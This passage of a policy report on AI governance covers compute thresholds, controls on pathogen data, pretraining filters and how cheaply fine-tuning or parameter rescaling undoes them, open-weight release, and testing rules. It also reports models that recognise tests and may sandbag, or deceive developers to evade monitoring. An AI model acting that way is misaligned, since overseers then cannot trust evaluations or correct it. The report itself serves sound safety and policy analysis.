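| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species or avoid detection | Users prove their identity |
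| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Users need approval for each purpose |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than natural ones | Users also pass screening in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment". They would run their code on a secure computer that holds the data, and could take away only results that had passed a check. The environment would also stop them from exporting the parameters of models trained on highly hazardous data. A home user with a powerful GPU would not have the restricted data to train on.

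Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. The rules would cover all scientists, not only those with government grants, and would guarantee quick decisions and a right of appeal.

The proposal's main limitation is that it covers only newly created data, so anyone can still download the virus sequences already in public databases. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that the most dangerous abilities depend on functional data, which are laboratory measurements of how changes to a virus affect its behaviour. These data take money and expertise to produce, so a few laboratories could control access to them. However, some models already use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will reproduce, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their levels would need revision if this approach works widely.

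Maiwald and colleagues found some support for restricting data. When they removed certain virus families from the training data of a 650-million-parameter model, it became worse mainly at predicting proteins from those families. The model did not readily compensate by learning from related viruses.

Restrictions could also slow useful research. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) contrasts the proposal with the White House's Genesis Mission, which aims to train AI on very large scientific datasets. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia writer who admires the proposal wonders how it would have worked early in that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but officials would first have to recognise the outbreak. In *Biological data governance in an age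 of AI* (*Science*, 2026), supporters of the restrictions ask governments to reassess them regularly.

### Removing dangerous text before training

Developers can also filter hazardous material out of their own training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that never learned dangerous biology would be hard to teach it later. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with filtered data and some without.

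The filter started with a list of terms that another AI model had extracted from 24,453 scientific documents about biological threats. The strictest version removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the pre-training documents. In a less strict version, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much compute as training.

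O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless facts that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. The models trained on filtered data knew much less about the target topics. When they had to judge each answer separately, they did no better than chance. Their general knowledge did not measurably suffer.

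O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps. Previous safeguards, which developers add after pre-training, usually fail within a few hundred steps.

That is still a small job for one machine. At the speed DLYuanGod's MegaTrain reached with a 7-billion-parameter model, an RTX 3090 would process 305 million tokens in less than five days. Pre-training the same model would take the card about 23 years. Half of the attacks used LoRA, which needs far less memory, so a home user might not need offloading for those.

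O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone able to run 100 training steps could probably run thousands more. They expect good training text to be harder to get than compute, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Filtering therefore works best together with data controls, because the model lacks the knowledge and an attacker cannot easily get the text needed to restore it.

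Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, reduced this problem, but no model resisted fine-tuning combined with supplied text. Filtering seems to work better for removing precise facts than for preventing general behaviour, such as a willingness to write abusive text.

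### Tests of filtering in 2026

Later studies have reached different conclusions about how durable filtering is. Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, removed all virus proteins from the training data of their protein models. The filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at virus tasks but about as good at others, and the gap on virus tasks grew with model size. Scaling the unfiltered models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters made them better at predicting the effects of mutations. The filtered models got 99% of that improvement for non-virus proteins but only 36% for virus proteins.

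Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored the lost performance. For the largest model, this took at most 2.4 × 10^19 operations, or less than $80 of rented H100 time. An RTX 3090 running at 30 TFLOPS would need about nine days. Training every parameter of this model takes about 36 GB at 12 bytes per parameter, so offloading would help the 3090, which has 24 GB. The tests measured predictions about proteins, not the ability to cause harm, but the fine-tuning used public data and cost little.

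This weakens one argument for releasing the weights of biological models. Developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing them, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, question the Deep Ignorance result itself. They rescaled some of the filtered model's parameters in a way that left its answers unchanged but altered how it responded to further training. They then fine-tuned it for 293 steps and compared it with the original models:

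| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered and rescaled | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling, which takes little compute and no extra data, made the filtered model much easier to retrain. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance of its own, but their results support a weaker claim. Rescaling removed the whole gap on the training questions but only about 60% of it on new ones, with three runs per model and margins of several percentage points. The researchers also did not repeat the 10,000-step attack.

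Developers may be able to make data filtering harder to undo. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered data with steps that made the model worse at predicting the unwanted text, using medical text as a test case. Its 1-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as an ordinary filtered model to match an unfiltered one. If the same factor applied to the Deep Ignorance attack, the RTX 3090 would need about three months instead of five days. That would discourage some people, but one person could still carry out the attack.

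### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues want governments to restrict research as well as large training runs. Their draft agreement would ban research that brings AI closer to superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) or makes the agreement harder to verify. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

Otherwise, they argue, the falling cost of training would eventually make consumer computers dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers, and they think it would be morally undesirable to try.

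Sudden advances could make training-compute thresholds less useful. By one estimate, the transformer cut the compute needed for training about sevenfold, a gain that would ordinarily take roughly two years. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little compute that thresholds would no longer matter.

Governments would rely on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with researchers to enforce the restrictions. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that permitted medium-sized training runs used only approved methods.

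There are serious objections to restricting research. It limits what scientists may study and publish, and it gives governments a reason to track individual researchers. It would also block benefits, since a method that makes training cheaper helps universities as much as companies. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They reply that governments already restrict nuclear research, and that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would threaten freedom more than the restrictions would. Their reply depends on their view that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, so it does little to justify restrictions whose only purpose is to keep a disclosure law effective.

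Barnett supports some restrictions but doubts they would be easy to enforce. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and governments could hide their own programmes in classified facilities. If AI systems can do the research themselves, watching human researchers will achieve much less. Barnett also rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, so a government would need to stop a project before its methods are published.

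### Could a regulator have stopped MegaTrain?

MegaTrain shows how hard it would be to apply a rule controlling research methods. Its four developers worked at Notre Dame and Lehigh, two American universities, rather than at a leading AI company. They published the paper and the code, so anyone could download the code by the time a regulator could read about the method.

Even with advance notice, a regulator would have struggled to classify MegaTrain. It leaves the draft agreement's compute limits intact but weakens its memory limit, so the regulator could have called it either ordinary engineering or research that makes the agreement harder to verify.

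A ban on MegaTrain would have been hard to defend, because its developers wrote it to help users, small companies and laboratories without enough GPUs. It would also have achieved little, because similar software already existed. To keep home users from using offloading, governments would have had to suppress a whole line of research years before anyone used it to train a 100-billion-parameter model.

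### The case for restricting the release of weights

Home users can fine-tune a very large model only if somebody has released one. The companies that can afford to pre-train such a model are few and easy to find, and public releases are visible. A rule on releases would therefore affect home users without anyone monitoring their computers.

The strongest reason to restrict releases is that developers cannot take them back. A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, block accounts and fix faults. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company can do none of this for their copies, and they can remove many of the model's built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it. Barnett rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. If only a small group received the weights, authorities might be able to stop the weights from spreading, but could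 not easily prove that nobody had made another copy.

Biological models also have no representation of a user's intent and cannot refuse a request, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out. Most of the protection therefore has to come from outside the model, for example from limits on who can use it.

### The case for openness

According to O'Brien and colleagues, releasing weights lets outside researchers study a model and find its faults, lets people who could never afford to train one build on it, and keeps control of AI from resting with a few companies. MegaTrain would also be much less useful without open-weight models to fine-tune.

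Safety research also depends on openness. Rosati and colleagues could test the filtered Deep Ignorance model only because O'Brien and colleagues had released it. If a company had kept the model private, outsiders would have had to trust its claim that filtering worked.

Restrictions by one country would also leave gaps. Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose models people fine-tune around the world, are Chinese companies, and an American rule would not stop them from publishing more. No rule would affect models people already have. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would ban new training runs as large as those behind DeepSeek's R1 and GPT-OSS-120B but let people keep using existing models.

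Developers also have options between full release and secrecy. Rathi and Radford (2026) suggest in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that a company could offer the public a filtered version of a private model and give trusted users the full one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) discusses releasing open models in stages and monitoring how people use them, but treats both as unsolved technical problems.

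Some researchers already withhold parts of their work. O'Brien and colleagues published their models but not the text they had filtered out. Maiwald and colleagues withheld their trained models, filtered data and fine-tuning code because their results could help someone undo a safeguard. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that restricting the most dangerous data would make it safer to release models openly, since an attacker would lack the material to retrain them.

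The case for restricting a model's release is strongest when the model would give the public a dangerous ability that existing open models lack, and much weaker when it only matches what people can already download.

### What the law requires before release

The current laws require disclosure and risk management, but not a licence. In the EU, the systemic-risk duties apply to a model trained with more than 10^25 operations even if the provider gives it away. The Commission can restrict the model's access to the market, but this would not delete copies already downloaded.

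In California, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. If a large developer's risk framework rules out releasing a model's weights in certain circumstances, the developer must comply, but the state does not decide what those circumstances are.

The EU's systemic-risk duties and California's frontier-model duties don't cover most of the models that one machine can train. GPT-OSS-120B, R1 and Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter model all probably took fewer than 10^25 operations to train, so their developers could release them without meeting either set of duties. The EU's basic rules for general-purpose models can still apply. Protein models like those Maiwald and colleagues retrained for less than $80 probably fall outside both laws. To affect what people can do at home, a rule on releases would have to cover models far below today's thresholds, and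 training compute alone would not show which of those models are dangerous.

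## Judging models by tests and developers by size

Training compute does not show which models are dangerous, so regulators could test what a model can do, watch how people use it after release, or regulate every large AI company regardless of how much compute its models take. Each approach would cover some models below the compute thresholds, but none would do much about a model that somebody fine-tunes at home and keeps private.

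### What capability tests measure

A capability test scores a model on a task. The simplest tests are sets of questions, such as the multiple-choice biology questions in WMDP-Bio. In practical tests, the model does a job, such as breaking into a simulated company network. In an uplift study, researchers give one group of people the model and another group only ordinary sources such as web search, then compare how well the groups do. Uplift studies come closest to measuring what a malicious person could achieve with a model, but they are slow and expensive.

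A test score does not depend on how the developer built the model. A distilled model that can plan a cyberattack as well as its teacher gets the same score, even if its training took a hundredth as many operations.

AI companies run many of these tests on their own models. The *Advanced AI Framework* from Anthropic (2026), written mainly for the US federal government, would legally require large developers to test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Developers would also publish summaries of the results and, at least every six months, a report on the overall level of risk.

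Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would also have to engage an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, get access to the company's most capable models and publish a review of the company's conclusions.

A company that chooses its own evaluator has a reason to choose a lenient one. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. It also accepts that a mature system of independent evaluation doesn't exist yet.

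OpenAI's proposal for federal rules has a similar gap, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It gives much more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how to measure risks or who would assess them. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in the House of Representatives, would give part of this work to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* explains that CAISI would license the organisations that audit large frontier developers.

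### What tests can miss

Good tests take a lot of skilled work. *RE-Bench* (2024), by Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR, compares models with human experts on seven AI research tasks. The human results came from 71 attempts of eight hours each, or 568 hours of work.

The number of models makes the cost a bigger problem. Pistillo and Villalobos mention more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, and testing them all would cost more than $800 million even at $10,000 each.

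Tests can also miss abilities. A model may score low only because the testers gave it poor instructions, too little time to reason or the wrong tools. OpenAI tried to avoid this in its worst-case test of GPT-OSS, but few organisations could do the same for every model, and somebody may later find a better method.

Some models can tell when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Joe Needham and colleagues, 2025) measured this using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, against 92% for people. Models have improved a great deal since then. A model that recognises a test could behave better than it does in ordinary use, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

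A model can also score higher than its skills justify. If the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had found and used the answers to their test, the score would have been a poor measure of the skills OpenAI wanted to test, although the break-in revealed a lot about their hacking ability.

Testing can cover home users' models only indirectly, because a regulator cannot order a test of a model that only its user knows about. But the developer of an open-weight model can test it before release, both as it is and after fine-tuning, and the results would indicate what people might do with it at home.

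### Incident reports

Regulators can also learn from incident reports. Anthropic's framework would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These include theft of a model's weights and loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

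A reporting duty works only if companies can tell which incidents it covers. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research group LawAI, discusses two incidents in 2026. OpenAI did not report one in May that involved RubyGems, a service for sharing software. It has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the EU's reporting duty covers may be part of the reason.

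Incident reporting does not fill the gap below the thresholds either, because current laws usually require it only for models trained with more than a set amount of compute. A law could drop that condition, but the reports would still come after something had gone wrong.

### Rules for models in use

*Beyond Training*, by Ansari, examines ways to govern a model during inference instead of training. It sorts 20 mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates how ready each is. One mechanism is reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Commercial technology already supports 15 of the 20.

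The top rating, "currently deployable", means only that a major provider uses the underlying technology. A mechanism can get that rating even if it isn't reliable enough for a regulator or can't withstand cheating. A second rater checked seven of the 20 ratings, agreed with five and put the other two one step lower.

Ansari also compares the EU's AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and the UK's emerging non-statutory rules, and finds that none of them attaches an obligation to inference. This is best read as a claim about what triggers the rules, because a provider whose model crosses the EU threshold has duties that continue while people use it, such as reporting incidents. But computation during use doesn't count towards the threshold. The laws in California, New York and Illinois, which Ansari doesn't cover, have the same gap.

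Extra inference can replace training. In Ansari's example, repeated attempts or longer reasoning cut the training compute needed to reach a given ability from 10^26 operations to 10^24, which is below every current threshold.

Cloud companies could help enforce rules on inference, as they could with training. This would be harder because a training run involves one large customer for weeks or months, while a popular model handles huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by other programs. Monitoring individual requests also reveals far more about people than recording chip-hours.

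How well the mechanisms work depends on who is trying to evade them. A company that runs a model could lie about which model it is, and a user could spread suspicious requests over many fake accounts. Ansari rates none of the mechanisms as adequate against a government that runs the model itself.

Controls outside a model, such as a platform's checks on its customers, can still work after fine-tuning removes the controls inside it. But a person who runs a downloaded model at home does not use a platform. Ansari rates commercial services and treats home use as a gap in the ratings.

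### Regulating companies by size

Another option is to regulate the company instead of the model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this "entity-based" approach in a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The rules might cover companies that spend more than a set amount each year on computing or on AI research and development, and would often concern their procedures and activities. Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep some rules for particular models and uses but give them less weight.

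Regulating developers according to their spending avoids several problems with training-compute thresholds. A company's total spending does not fall just because one of its models becomes cheaper to train. Spending on computing also includes reinforcement learning, synthetic data, failed experiments and inference, so regulators would not have to decide which operations count. Rules about a company's conduct could also cover risks that arise before a model's release, such as the Hugging Face break-in, which began during a test inside OpenAI.

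California's SB 53 already uses company size to decide which developers have its heavier duties. Anthropic proposed similar size thresholds in July 2025, as PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* reports, and again in its 2026 framework.

| Rule or proposal | Training compute | Size of the company |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, heavier duties | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million |
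| Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025 | No figure | Annual spending on AI R&D or computing |
| Anthropic, July 2025 | No figure | Revenue of about $100 million, or R&D or capital spending of about $1 billion |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | More than 10^25 operations | AI revenue above $500 million, or AI R&D spending above $1 billion |

The Great American AI Act would go further than California in exempting small developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft adds a revenue threshold to the definition of a frontier developer. So a person who crossed the compute threshold at home would probably avoid even the lighter duties that California imposes.

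The main objection is that these rules miss small actors. A firm with ten employees can distil a strong model without much revenue or a large research budget, and the result may be as dangerous as a large company's model. Defenders can reply that the largest companies usually reach new abilities first, so regulating them gives everyone else some warning. Epoch AI estimates that a gaming card can run equally capable models within a year, so the warning may be short.

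In comments on a draft policy report for California, LawAI preferred thresholds based on training compute, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. It wanted a threshold that was clear, measurable, verifiable and correlated with risk, and considered compute the best option for now. It expected any threshold to become obsolete, so it wanted governments to be able to update the definitions quickly.

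The number of users is another possible measure. One section of a draft statute by Ball has a threshold of 25 million monthly users in the United States, counting people who log in to the developer's system or send it requests through other software. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer does neither, so even a very popular open-weight model could stay below the threshold.

### The dispute over 10^25 operations

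Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, calling the 10^26 threshold an acceptable starting point but warning that it might miss some powerful models. Its June 2026 framework lowered the threshold to 10^25 and combined it with the revenue and spending test. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta would meet both conditions.

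In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the bill's 10^25 threshold. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

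Anthropic's chief executive kept campaigning for federal legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the size of the risks depends on choices that developers and governments make. Sacks responded on 30 November with two more specific objections, reported in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He argued that the proposed threshold is about 100 times too low to single out leading models, which take about 10^27 operations, and that large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

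The argument about cost has some merit. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 1.5 × 10^25 operations cost about $15 million. At that price, a well-funded start-up could afford a training run of 10^25 operations. If compliance cost $1 million, it would equal 10% of the cost of a $10 million training run but only 0.1% of a $1 billion research budget.

The number of models above 10^25 is also likely to grow quickly. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast between 103 and 306 of them by the end of 2028. They found that a moving threshold, covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would capture a steadier number, about 14 to 16 new models a year.

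Sacks's objection depends on whether the bill keeps the framework's second condition. If it does, a start-up that used 10^25 operations to train a model would stay exempt until it had more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic would adjust the revenue figure only for inflation, so more companies would cross it as the industry grew. That would support Sacks's word "eventually", but companies above either limit would not be small.

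Sacks's figure of 10^27 may describe the largest training runs, but it does not represent the whole frontier well. According to McCandlish, even a threshold of 10^26 would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

### Criticism from safety advocates

Safety advocates attacked the same bill as too weak, mostly for reasons unrelated to the compute threshold. The bill would let evaluators certify themselves without meeting any standard, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). Anthropic's own framework had suggested standards, ratings and possibly licences for evaluators.

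The Commerce Department would also need a federal court's permission to block a model, and the court would not have to defer to the department or to independent evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) adds that the department could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic. The bill would override state laws on frontier AI, and Hashim points out that only Congress could then strengthen the rules.

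Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the framework's ideas into legislative language but did not include everything the company wanted. He promised to revise the part on state law and said it was probably time to reconsider the level of risk the bill uses. He defended the role of the courts, saying that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse.

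In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that reply unsatisfactory. Mowshowitz thinks the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone.

### Should laws use compute thresholds at all?

Joshua Achiam and Yo Shavit, AI researchers who have worked at OpenAI, disagreed in June 2026 about whether laws should use compute thresholds at all. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom had asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that thresholds are the best available tool for reducing the burden of regulation. Without a simple filter, a government judging actual risk would have to assess many more models, most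 of them harmless.

Michelle Lopes Maldonado argues the opposite in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. When the Biden administration chose 10^26 operations in 2023, no model on the market had used that many. Epoch AI has since projected about 30 notable models above that figure by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Maldonado argues that the threshold will burden developers of harmless models while missing dangerous models that need less compute because of distillation or more efficient training.

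She recommends that Congress direct CAISI to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities, in consultation with companies, and update it regularly. This would address the right thing, but developers might not know whether the law covered a model until they had trained and tested it. CAISI could publish early warning signs, such as planned training compute, to help them tell sooner.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before governments choose stricter rules. This approach leaves more of the work to companies, which design their own safety practices and publish the evidence behind them. Public bodies then check their claims. The report recommends strengthening independent evaluation and making sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also recommends that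 California prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. California's own review of its rules makes similar recommendations on testing and incident reports.

### Three test cases

Three examples show where the approaches differ:

- A large company trains a frontier model with 5 × 10^25 operations.
- A small firm fine-tunes a 14-billion-parameter model on a stronger model's answers. As with DeepSeek's student model, the total is about 1.5 × 10^24 operations, nearly all from the original training.
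- One person spends a week fine-tuning an open-weight model on a home computer and keeps the result private.

| Approach | Large company's frontier model | Small firm's distilled model | One person's fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 threshold (US states) | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| 10^25 threshold (EU) | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| Capability tests for every model | Covered | Covered, at a high cost for the firm | Missed unless the person comes forward |
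| Monitoring of models in use | Covered | Covered if the firm offers it as an online service | Missed |
| Rules for large developers | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| Anthropic's combined test | Covered | Missed | Missed |

Compute is easy to estimate before a model is trained, but it is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model will be. Capability tests are more informative, though they are expensive and can only be run once the model exists. This is why Heim and Koessler, Ansari, and LawAI all want to combine compute with other measures.

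How a rule combines compute with other criteria affects which models it covers. Anthropic's framework requires a model to exceed 10^25 operations and its developer to be large, so it covers fewer models than the compute threshold would alone. The EU's approach can cover more, because the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 as a systemic risk. But the Commission has to learn about the model first, which is much more likely with a popular product than with a file on somebody's home computer.

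If compute alone determines which models are tested, dangerous models below the threshold go untested. These include the distilled model and the home fine-tune, and adding a revenue criterion would not change that. Regulators could instead require more testing of the open-weight models that small firms and home users start from, including tests after fine-tuning. That requirement would need a different trigger, since most models that one machine can train fall below today's compute thresholds.
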